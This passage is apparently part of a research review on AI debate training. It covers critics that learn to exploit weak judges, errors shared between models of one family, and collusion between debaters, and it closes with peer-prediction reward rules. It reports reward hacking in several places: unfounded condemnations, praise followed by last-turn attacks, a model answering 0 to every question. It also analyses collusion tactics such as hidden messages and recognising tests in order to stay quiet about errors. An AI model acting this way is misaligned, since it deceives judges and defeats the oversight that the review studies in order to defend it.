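At the same time, the weak judge's verdicts got worse, and after about 50 training steps it increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to harshly condemn correct and incorrect solutions alike, calling them incomplete or inadequate without identifying an error. It also learned to call a solution correct in its first speech and then criticise it in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer. The same behaviour appeared more slowly when the judge was a copy of Qwen3.

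The proposer could still improve because its training compared each solution with other solutions to the same problem. Even if most right solutions lose, they still score better on average as long as wrong ones lose more often.

These results are preliminary. They come from one random seed, and the researchers spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts. When Qwen3 was the judge, the accuracy curves of the different training methods were no longer clearly separate.

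The two experiments conflict less than they first appear to. In both, the proposer improved and the critic learned to make unfounded attacks. Those attacks did less damage in DeepMind's experiment, where the judge was much stronger and the critic had to be brief. Nobody has varied the judge, the speaking order and the word limit separately, so it isn't clear which matters most. Carro and colleagues reviewed both experiments in October 2026 and still considered judge exploitation an open problem.

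### Does the critic need to be trained?

Training the critic causes much of this trouble and makes the process slower and more expensive. A developer could instead train only the proposer and prompt a fixed model to act as the critic.

In July 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies scalable oversight, reported that a fixed critic did about as well as an optimised one. The group generated many responses and selected the ones that did best with the judge. This was a stand-in for training, which would have updated the weights and taken more compute.

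For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. The judge, Qwen3.6-35B, gave a probability that each solution was right. Selecting the best of n means drawing n solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and keeping the one with the highest score. If N solutions are ranked from 1 for the lowest score to N for the highest, the chance of selecting the one with rank i is

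(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a random pick. A larger n simulates stronger training. The researchers optimised the critic the same way, but kept the critiques that most lowered the solution's score.

The main test used 28 questions: programming problems, visual puzzles, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. When the researchers selected programs by the judge's score alone, the scores rose and accuracy fell, much as in DeepMind's baseline. Adding an ordinary critique reversed this on programs and also reduced judge hacking on the proofs. Selecting the most damaging of ten critiques added almost nothing on any of the three tasks.

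Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on programs and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. Compared with giving the proposer the same amount of extra text to think in, debate also did better on programs and puzzles but worse on proofs.

Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, by contrast, concluded that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. Their preliminary runs with a frozen critic did about as well as the baseline or worse. *RLAC* (2025), which trained a critic to find factual errors and failing test cases, also reports that trained critics beat fixed ones.

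Several differences could explain the disagreement:

- **How far the proposer can adapt.** Arcadia's proposer could only choose among solutions that an unchanged model had already written. Over many updates, DeepMind's proposer could develop a new trick that a fixed critic always overlooked, and then use it on every problem.
- **How many critiques each solution faces.** Arcadia averaged the judge's scores over all 50 critiques of a solution, while in DeepMind's method each solution receives one critique at a time. In a follow-up analysis, an Arcadia researcher found that averaging over more critiques helped a great deal, while picking the strongest rarely did. The fixed critic may therefore have done well because its occasional bad critiques cancelled out.
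- **What the critic could do.** Arcadia's critics had no private reasoning. They often raised several false objections before reaching a real one, which could make the judge distrust them. Arcadia also forbade its critics to concede, while DeepMind's standard instructions told the critic to confirm correct work. Without training on 1 − r to override such an instruction, a frozen critic might concede too often to be much of an opponent.
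- **The task.** One failing input can settle a dispute about a program. On five of ten programming problems, the optimised critic did help, apparently because it was better at working out such inputs. On one where it did harm, even the strongest critiques failed to find one.
- **The judge.** Arcadia's judge gave one-word verdicts, while DeepMind's reasoned at length and voted eight times. This is probably a minor factor, since letting Arcadia's judge reason on the programming problems left the comparison between critics unchanged.

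Neither result is conclusive. Arcadia's estimates became noisier as selection grew stricter, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from optimising the critic. DeepMind's runs with frozen critics were preliminary, and the paper gives no accuracy figures for them. Both findings could also be right if a fixed critic is good enough early in training but fails once the proposer has learned its weaknesses. Arcadia's researchers raise a similar possibility.

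A developer could distinguish between these explanations by training the same proposer on the same problems, with the same judge and learning rate, under four conditions: no critic, a fixed critic, a fixed critic whose critiques are averaged in groups, and a critic trained alongside the proposer. The critic should have its own weights, because training a shared model to criticise could also change how it solves problems. Training should continue well past the point where the proposer trained without a critic starts to decline.

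If a fixed critic is enough, accuracy should stay as high with it as with the trained critic. If the critic has to adapt, the proposer trained against the fixed critic should improve for a while and then get worse, even though its reward keeps rising. If averaging explains Arcadia's result, grouped critiques should do clearly better than single ones. Repeating the experiment on programs and mathematics would show whether the answer depends on the task.

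### Better solutions from dishonest critics

A proposer can improve even when its critic makes false claims, because a false claim can still lead the judge to the correct verdict. In one of Arcadia's examples, a program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network. For a small network with a centre and two ends, starting from the centre, the program's formula gives 6. One critique also got 6, called the agreement accidental, and left the judge 59% confident in the program. A stronger critique put the correct value at 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. The judge was right to reject the program, but the correct value is 5, because the walker needs one step to reach an end and an average of four more to reach the other. Arcadia presents the stronger critique as a successful counterexample, which it was when measured by proposer accuracy.

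Debate also doesn't train critics to tell the judge what they can work out. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train two critics while keeping the proposer fixed. The first was rewarded for correctly labelling solutions as right or wrong, and learned to do so fairly well. The second was rewarded when the judge reached the right verdict, and improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely. A critic that can identify the right answer may therefore learn which attacks mislead the judge more easily than it learns to convince the judge of that answer.

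A developer who wants honest critiques can reward the critic for verified claims instead of votes. In *RLAC*, the critic predicts one factual error in a biography or one test that a program will fail. It gets a reward of 1 if an outside check confirms the error and 0 if not, however persuasive the critique sounds.

On eight-sentence biographies, this method raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% but needed 5.7 times as many checks. Wikipedia settled disputes about the biographies, and tests settled disputes about the programs. Without such a check, the critic's reward again depends on what the judge believes.

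The proposer's accuracy is also an incomplete measure of its honesty, because it can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. On research or policy questions, where readers often need the argument itself, rewarding only the final answer could leave misleading reasoning uncorrected. Kenton and colleagues list such tasks, which have no clear answer key, as the most important next test.

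## What changes when both debaters are the same model?

In DeepMind's training experiment, one model wrote both the solutions and the critiques. Debate needs an equally skilled opponent, and a second copy of the model is the easiest one to get. If both roles use the same weights, the opponent improves whenever the model does. But a copy has the same gaps in its knowledge, so a model that has learned a false version of a theorem may rely on it as proposer and then overlook the mistake as critic.

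Debaters can also have the same gaps when they are different models. Models from one family, such as a large and a small version from the same developer, usually share much of their training data and methods. Models from different developers may still make similar mistakes because they learn from similar public text.

### One set of weights, two rewards

Training a model against copies of itself, known as self-play, produced some of the strongest programs for Go and chess. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) notes that in certain two-player zero-sum games, self-play is guaranteed to reach optimal play, given a large enough model and enough computing power. But a fallible judge decides who wins a debate, not fixed rules as in chess, so optimal play may include exploiting the judge.

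The developer also has to credit each role separately, using the proposer's reward to train the solution and the critic's reward to train the critique. The two rewards add up to 1 in every debate, so if both roles received the total, every response would get the same reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens responses that get a higher reward than expected, so the model would learn nothing.

What counts as "more than expected" should also depend on the role. *SPIRAL* (2025), a method for training one model to play both sides of language games, scores each response by

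R − b,

where R is the reward and b is the average reward for that role. Suppose proposers average 0.75 and critics 0.25. Measured against a common average of 0.5, a solution that earned 0.6 would look good and a critique that earned 0.4 would look bad. Measured against their own roles, the solution scores −0.15 and the critique +0.15. Using a common average makes training noisier and less stable. DeepMind's method avoids the problem by comparing several responses to the same prompt.

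Even when each role gets separate credit, training one can affect the other because every update changes the weights they share. Training the critic to sound more certain could make the solutions sound more certain too. Kenton and colleagues list this interference as a possible drawback of sharing weights, and note that separate weights would double the memory needed. The effect could also be useful if learning to find errors helps the model avoid them.

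### Errors that neither side catches

Suppose a proposer gets 20 of 100 tasks wrong. A critic that misses 30% of errors, whatever their cause, leaves 6 undetected. A critic that makes the same mistakes as the proposer might miss 80% of the errors and leave 16. Adding a second independent critic would cut the 6 to about 2, while adding a copy of the first critic may catch few of the remaining errors.

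A critic can miss more of the proposer's errors without being less accurate overall. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models are both wrong:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) provides realistic values of ρ from a comparison of 21 AI judges of online shopping data. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

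The table applies the formula to 100 yes-or-no tasks, 20 of which the proposer gets wrong. The critic answers each task itself and objects whenever its answer differs from the proposer's.

| Critic | Critic's error rate | Correlation | Errors missed | False objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 0 | 6 | 24 |
| Different family | 30% | 0.34 | 12 | 18 |
| Same family | 30% | 0.53 | 16 | 14 |
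| Different family, weaker | 45% | 0.34 | 16 | 29 |

An equally accurate critic from another model family catches four more errors, but that advantage disappears if the new critic is much weaker. A more independent critic also raises more false objections (last column), because more of its mistakes fall on tasks the proposer got right. It therefore helps only if the judge can tell valid objections from false ones.

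### How similar are different models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Among the 71 models on Helm, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among the 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

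These comparisons probably overstate how much the models' blind spots overlap. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even models with little in common will often choose the same one. If the answer key is wrong, two models that choose the right answer will also seem to share a mistake.

High accuracy creates agreement too. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured similarity as

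(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of independent models with the same accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate the models, the more similar their mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend.

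Adding more models therefore brings less independent evidence than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. With k judges and an average correlation of ρ, a panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes, which comes to 2.2 for these nine. At the same correlation, no number of extra judges would raise it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been expected to share fewer than one such failure. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

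Newer models have shown less overlap on a different task. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 check whether AI agents' work met specific criteria. On average, their errors overlapped by 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. The errors may still not have been independent, because two verifiers that were each independently wrong on 20% of items would both be wrong on only about 11% of the items that either got wrong.

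### Favouring answers like their own

Shared mistakes also affect judging, because a judge that has learned the same falsehood as a proposer will tend to accept it. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Using a judge that didn't write the answers is therefore not enough to remove the bias.

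*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested the bias on wrong answers alone. Six models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged all six models' wrong answers. Every model accepted its own errors more often than other models' errors, even after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how readily judges accepted each model's errors. The judges weren't told who wrote each answer, so the likely causes are that a model has the same blind spots when judging as when answering, and that its own style is familiar to it.

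*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much checking improves final answers across 37 models and nine benchmarks. For example, if a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of the solutions a verifier accepts are right, the verifier's gain is 15 percentage points. Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from having a model from another family check them. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions more closely resembled the solver's.

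The strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models had already done much of the checking while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% of outputs from DeepSeek's models, but in only 1% to 2% of outputs from two older families.

### Do critics from another family help?

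Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that were written by Claude Opus 4.6 and contained 150 planted errors. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%.

Part of the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. The mixed pair found only about four percentage points more of the errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude's results also ranged from 29 to 56 errors per run, and the main comparison used its best run. Because the errors were planted, the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 is better at finding mistakes that Claude makes naturally.

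The two reviewers in the mixed pair still missed the same 65 errors, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent. Outside reviewers also raised their own false alarms, such as claiming that features or tools mentioned in the work didn't exist. A weaker outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit from mixing model families. They had 15 open models judge true and false claims, and read each model's verdict from its internal activity using a simple classifier called a probe. With one type of probe, the correlation between two models' errors fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Critics in a debate argue in text, so the results might differ there.

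Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%. A developer should therefore measure how often a particular proposer and critic share errors instead of assuming that another developer's model will make independent errors.

Researchers can find some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask both models about two opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false, and this check could prove that at least 2% to 11% were. The check misses shared errors when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

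The judge may also share the blind spot. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used debaters and a judge from the same model family in all five pairings, and DeepMind used Gemini models throughout. A mistake common to the family could get past the proposer, the critic and the judge without deliberate cooperation.

### When a copy can catch its own mistakes

A critic that shares the proposer's weights can still be useful, because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. In the same five pairings, models that solved 60% to 74% of problems on their own correctly judged 76% to 91% of the proposer's solutions. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 problems and judges 85 of its solutions correctly. At most 70 of those 85 correct verdicts can be acceptances of right solutions, so the model must have caught at least 15 of its 30 mistakes.

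How many errors a copy of a model can catch depends on the task. Lu and colleagues found larger gains in mathematics and logic puzzles than in questions that require recalling facts. If a model has learned the wrong date for an event, it will probably use the same wrong date to check its answer.

Changing how a model does the work can also make its mistakes less alike. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate programming tasks into formal specifications. When two attempts were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time if they used the same formal language, and 21.9% of the time if they used two deliberately different ones. On a second set of tasks, the rates were 10.1% and 5.7%, a larger difference.

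A critic's role and reward can also make a model report errors that it can detect but wouldn't otherwise mention. In DeepMind's experiment, the adversarial reward led the critic to point out steps that another copy of the same model had skipped. If the model can't detect the flaw, the reward will still push it to object, but probably to something else.

A developer can test whether a critic can't spot errors or just isn't reporting them by training a copy of it to label solutions right or wrong, as DeepMind did. If the copy learns to spot the errors, a better reward might get the critic to report them. If it still can't, the developer probably needs a critic with different knowledge or a tool that can check the work.

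## Could the debaters collude?

A critic that raises no objection to a wrong solution may have the same blind spot as the proposer, or it may have recognised the error and kept quiet. The transcript looks the same in both cases, but only the second is collusion, in which the debaters coordinate to pursue a shared aim at the judge's expense. A colluding critic already knows about the error and needs an incentive to report it.

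Parties can collude without communicating. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, distinguish explicit collusion, such as a secret agreement, from tacit collusion, in which each party watches what the other does and matches it. They cite simulations in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being programmed to collude. Debaters that learn from rewards could come to collude in a similar way if doing so increased both debaters' rewards.

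### Why constant-sum rewards leave nothing to share

Under constant-sum rewards, one debater gains only what the other loses, so no arrangement can raise both debaters' rewards. They might still try to trade favours across debates. Suppose the critic lets a false solution pass in one debate and loses 0.5, then the proposer makes an obvious mistake in the next and the critic regains the 0.5. Neither has gained anything overall. The proposer also has no reason to keep its side of the bargain. A cartel can punish a member that cheats by starting a price war, but a cheated critic can only retaliate by arguing as well as it can, which is what the developer wants.

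Kovařík and Carey note that each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. This payoff is known as the value of the game, and repetition doesn't change it. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020) sets out the folk theorem, by which each player in any equilibrium of an endlessly repeated game gets at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to minimise its payoff. Suppose the proposer can secure an average of 0.6 and the critic 0.4. Because the rewards add up to 1, neither can get more without pushing the other below its minimum, so every equilibrium gives them exactly 0.6 and 0.4. Irving and colleagues likewise concluded that letting debaters remember past debates would not change optimal play.

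This holds only while the rewards stay constant-sum. Irving and colleagues imagined a debater that could hack the debate software so that both sides win forever. Its opponent could win the current debate by reporting the attempt, but would have less reason to if it expected to benefit from the hack too.

### Paying both debaters when they agree

The debaters do have a joint gain to share if the critic earns 1 whenever its position matches the verdict and the proposer earns 1 whenever the judge accepts its solution. Suppose the proposer submits a false solution, which the judge accepts 80% of the time if the critic endorses it and 30% of the time if the critic objects. The average rewards are:

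| Payment rule | Critic's choice | Proposer | Critic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both earn from agreement | Endorse | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Both earn from agreement | Object | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Constant-sum | Endorse | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Constant-sum | Object | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

When both debaters are rewarded for agreeing, they can get the false solution accepted without planning to, because training reinforces whatever behavior earns more reward. Under constant-sum rewards, endorsing the false solution would lower the critic's reward by 0.5.

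A more careful judge doesn't fully remove the problem. If the judge accepts endorsed false solutions only 60% of the time, the critic scores higher in a single debate by objecting (0.7) than by endorsing (0.6). But if the two debaters swap roles each time, each averages 0.6 per debate when they always endorse each other's false work and 0.5 when they always expose it. Repeated play can then sustain mutual endorsement, by the folk theorem, when each debater can punish the other for breaking the arrangement. Ordinary debate training treats each debate separately, so this would require debaters that remember or anticipate other debates.

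Debaters would usually earn at least as much for right answers as for endorsed wrong ones, so their incentive to collude is strongest on problems they can't solve, or where a false answer convinces the judge more easily than the true one.

Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but rejected the idea for a similar reason. Nobody has a definition of honesty that a judge could apply directly, so the debaters could earn the reward by telling lies that agree with each other.

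### Debaters with an interest in the verdict

Constant-sum rewards prevent debaters from increasing their total reward by colluding, but both debaters might also have another aim, such as getting the judge to accept a program with a hidden back door. Holland and colleagues write a debater's overall objective as its success at the task plus a weight times its success at some other aim. This formula can also describe the case where both debaters have the same other aim.

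Let a be the share of the judge's votes that accept the program, and let w be how much each debater values acceptance compared with reward. The proposer's total is a + wa, and the critic's is

1 − a + wa = 1 − (1 − w)a.

If w is greater than 1, the critic does best by helping the program get accepted. If w is between 0 and 1, the critic does better in a single debate by objecting, but the debaters can still gain jointly from its silence because their combined payoff, 1 + 2wa, rises with a. Suppose w is 0.5 and the critic's silence raises a from 0.3 to 0.8. The proposer gains 0.75 and the critic loses 0.25. If they swap roles and do the same again, each ends the two debates 0.5 better off than if both critics had objected.

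In the doubly-efficient protocol, even a single debater can pursue a second aim by slightly skewing its probability estimates. Holland and colleagues warn that a bonus for accurate estimates may not stop this, because the debater's gain from the second aim can outweigh the bonus.

They propose letting the critic challenge a consistent bias across recent estimates as well as an error in one. Averaging over 100 estimates reveals a persistent bias about a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable from a single estimate, though the judge has to do more work. The method relies on the critic making the challenge, and a critic with the same second aim would not make it.

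### Will someone break ranks?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that developers can readily avoid collusion among AI systems, even very capable ones whose aims nobody trusts. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay that adapts the argument, explains that collusion is harder when there are many different systems with opposed objectives, and when they communicate little, cannot see what the others do and move only once, especially if a single defector can ruin the scheme. Developers already have practical reasons to set systems up this way, such as getting better answers from competing proposals and finding more faults with varied critics.

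Adding critics helps only if they don't all make the same choice. Suppose each of ten critics has a 20% chance of exposing a false solution. If they decide independently, at least one will expose it 89% of the time. If they are copies that all make the same choice, the chance of exposure stays at 20%.

Two-answer debate between copies of one model has most of the features that Drexler associates with collusion. There are only two debaters, they have the same training, they read each other's statements and they may meet thousands of times. However, one defector is enough to break collusion, since the judge hears from both sides.

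Sceptics of Drexler's argument think that sufficiently capable systems would cooperate anyway if cooperation left all of them better off. Each could predict how the others reason, then cooperate with those it expected to do the same. This would be easiest for copies of one model, because each can predict its partner's choice by considering what it would do in its partner's place. They wouldn't need to exchange messages, so blocking communication wouldn't stop them. On this view, designers can't reliably keep capable systems opposed to one another, because that would require far more control over a model's aims than current training provides.

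Drexler replies that a system can perform a task extremely well without being an agent that looks for allies. The disagreement is therefore partly about what goals future systems will have. Two copies that each pursue only their own reward still have opposed interests in a constant-sum debate, however well they predict each other. The sceptics' argument is stronger if both copies aim for the same outcome in the world.

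### Training before the debaters would collude

Kenton and colleagues accept much of the sceptics' concern. They write in their DeepMind post that debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs try as hard as they can to win, and that models which are already misaligned "could easily collude" to fool the judge. They propose starting debate training before models are inclined to collude, and training them in a way that "locally precludes collusion". The critic's reward of 1 − r does this because the critic gets more reward for shifting slightly towards exposing the proposer's errors than for shifting towards hiding them. Once the models have learned to compete, a developer could occasionally run full debates during use to catch bad behaviour.

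The starting point matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces. Suppose the algorithm compares eight critiques of the same false solution. If the critic exposes the error 5% of the time, at least one of the eight will do so in about a third of cases, and the update will favour it. If the critic exposes the error 0.1% of the time, at least one will do so in less than 1% of cases. When all eight endorse the solution and the judge gives them the same reward, the critic learns nothing from the comparison.

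There is little direct evidence on whether this works. DeepMind's critics conceded less as training went on, but nobody had given those models a shared reason to deceive the judge. In September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues reported that debate training was slow to stop models from underperforming as instructed, though they ruled out collusion between the debaters as the cause.

### Designing against collusion

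Running the debaters in separate contexts stops the critic from reading the proposer's private reasoning or agreeing on a plan beforehand. But the critic still has to read the solution, and Idowu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models hid messages in ordinary text and an overseer could not detect them. Holland and colleagues suggest shorter exchanges or less precise estimates, which would leave less room for hidden information but might make verdicts less accurate. Neither measure would stop copies of a model from colluding by independently reaching the same decision.

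Irving and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite, letting each debater see the other's internal activations from earlier turns. Intentional lies would then be easy to discover, though not always easy to refute. That would help a critic trying to win, but it would also give a colluding pair an excellent way to coordinate. Irving and colleagues also suggested using a new pair of debaters at each step, so that a later debater has no reward at stake in defending an earlier one's lie. The judge would then have to decide who won each step, which can be much harder than judging a whole debate.

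Using a model from another developer makes a shared hidden aim less likely, although similar training could still produce similar aims. A developer with several suitable critics could choose one at random after the proposer has finished, so the proposer can't count on getting one that will collude.

Competition authorities break up cartels by rewarding the first member to confess. Idowu and colleagues describe how the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. They suggest similar rewards for AI agents that report collusion, and separate whistleblower agents to find it.

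In the earlier example, where both debaters gained from agreement, the critic averaged 0.8 for endorsing a false solution and 0.7 for objecting. A bonus of 0.15 for each successful objection would raise the average for objecting to about 0.81, making it the better choice. The bonus would also encourage false objections, so someone has to verify the error before awarding it. If the critic has other reasons to want the false solution accepted, the bonus has to outweigh those too.

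*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) shows that a designer could in theory cancel out an agent's private interests in this way, because the designer can make an AI system's rewards as large as necessary without spending money. The result assumes that the agents hold suitably different beliefs about one another. It also assumes that the agents respond to the rewards on offer, which is least certain for a model with hidden aims.

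Kovařík and Carey suggest holding a second debate about whether a debater argued fairly. They accept that this question may be harder to judge than the original one, and debaters that colluded in the first debate could collude in the second.

A developer who already knows where the errors are can check a critic's reports without relying on either debater. OpenAI used inserted bugs to train CriticGPT, and a developer could also use them to look for collusion. The developer could show the critic the same wrong solutions twice, in separate contexts, presented once as its partner's work and once as another model's, with the wording changed to hide the author's style. If the critic simply can't detect an error, it should miss it both times. If it reported 80 of 100 errors when it believed a stranger had made them and 50 when it believed its partner had, the difference would be very unlikely to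 be due to chance. The critic might trust its partner rather than share an aim with it, but the developer would need to correct either problem.

The developer can also use known errors to penalise silence during training. If endorsing a false solution gains the critic 0.1 on average, and one false solution in ten is a test, a penalty of more than 1 for endorsing a test solution would exceed the gain on average. The developer would have to include correct solutions and penalise false objections to them, or the critic could avoid the penalty by objecting to everything.

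A colluding critic could defeat these tests by recognising them. It might report bugs that a person had inserted and stay silent about errors the proposer had made or marked with a hidden signal. The safest errors to test with are therefore the proposer's own wrong solutions to problems whose answers the developer has kept secret. But someone must already have solved these problems, and a capable pair of debaters might behave well on them and collude only on work that nobody else can check.

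## Can honest reports be rewarded without a judge?

Debate needs a judge who can tell which side is right. Peer prediction is a family of rules for rewarding reports without a judge. Several reporters answer the same questions separately, and each one's reward depends on how its answers relate to the others'. Economists and computer scientists designed these rules for people, such as customers rating products or students grading one another's essays.

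Suppose two AI reviewers each say whether a program has a defect. Half of all programs do, and each reviewer is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The simplest rule gives each reviewer 1 point when they agree and 0 when they don't. Honest reviewers are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they each get 0.68 points on average. But if both always say "no defect", they each get 1 point without reading any code.

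Language models can learn to earn rewards for agreement by giving the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, that was rewarded on science questions when its answer matched the majority of its own answers. It learned to answer 0 to every question. In one case it correctly calculated 68.4 grams of sugar in its reasoning, but still answered 0 and received the full reward.

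Rewarding agreement can also punish honesty. If only 10% of programs have defects, a reviewer that finds one should expect the other reviewer to report "no defect" 62% of the time, so it can expect a higher reward for reporting "no defect" too. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) solved this by treating each report as a forecast of the other report. Here, "defect" would count as a forecast that the other reviewer has a 38% chance of reporting a defect, and "no defect" as a forecast of 22%. The scoring rule gives the highest average reward for the forecast the reviewer believes. This makes honest reporting an equilibrium, even when a reviewer expects the other to disagree.

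The designer has to know these percentages in advance, and reviewers can still score higher than honest ones by all giving the same answer whatever the program. If half of the programs have defects and the score is 1 minus the squared error of the forecast, honest reviewers get 0.78 and reviewers that always say "no defect" get 0.90. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that this problem is unavoidable when two reporters answer a single yes-or-no question and report nothing else.

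### Subtracting empty agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, avoided the problem by using several questions. Their rule pays for agreement on the same program and subtracts the rate at which the reviewers' reports on different programs match. Matches on different programs can't come from reading the same code, so their rate measures how often the reviewers would agree out of habit.

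| Strategy | Agreement on the same program | Agreement across different programs | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both always say "no defect" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both guess at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One is honest, one reports the opposite of what it finds | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| Both report the opposite of what they find | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

Honesty is an equilibrium, and no other pair of strategies earns a higher reward. Two reviewers that both reverse their findings earn the same reward, but they would have to switch together. Dasgupta and Ghosh also proved that honesty is essentially the only equilibrium if there is any chance that a trusted reporter is among those answering each question.

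The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Honest reviewers are right more than half the time, and their errors are independent once the truth is fixed.
- The programs are similar enough that reviewers can't tell which ones the rule will use for the subtraction.
- Reviewers don't know who their partners are, so they can't make a deal.
- Reviewers care only about the payment. Shnayder and colleagues give the example of someone who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it more business.
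- There are only two possible answers.

The reward also shrinks when one answer is rare. If 10% of programs have defects, honest reviewers agree across different programs 62% of the time, which leaves a reward of about 0.06. A developer would need many programs to distinguish this reward from chance.

When reviewers can choose among more than two answers, they may gain by merging some of them. Suppose they grade defects from 1 to 5, and a reviewer that sees a 2 often has a partner that sees a 1. They can agree more often if both report 1 whether they see a 1 or a 2. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments from online courses and found that neighbouring grades did tend to occur together. Their rule, correlated agreement, therefore also rewards pairs of different answers that occur together more often than by chance. Under this rule, merging grades doesn't increase a reviewer's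 reward, but it may not reduce it either.

### Surprisingly common answers

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, needed only one question but many respondents. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The score for an answer is

log(x / y),

where x is the share of respondents who gave it and y is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

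Suppose a large panel of the reviewers described above checks a defective program, and 80% report a defect. Those who found the defect predict that 68% of the panel will report one, and the others predict 32%. The geometric mean of all the panel's predictions is about 58%, so "defect" is more common than predicted and scores 0.31. "No defect" is less common than predicted and scores −0.62.

The method works because people who hold an opinion usually think it is more common than other people think it is. They therefore expect the panel to underestimate how common it is. Prelec showed that the truthful answer has the highest expected score even for respondents who believe they are in the minority.

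### When reviewers share mistakes

Peer prediction can't tell whether reviewers agree because they noticed the same defect or because they made the same mistake. If the correlation between the two reviewers' errors is ρ and each is still right 80% of the time, their average reward under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is

0.18 + 0.32ρ.

Reviewers would earn 0.35, nearly twice as much as independent reviewers, if their mistakes had a correlation of 0.53, the average for same-family judges in the shopping-data comparison described earlier. They would earn 0.50 if they made exactly the same mistakes.

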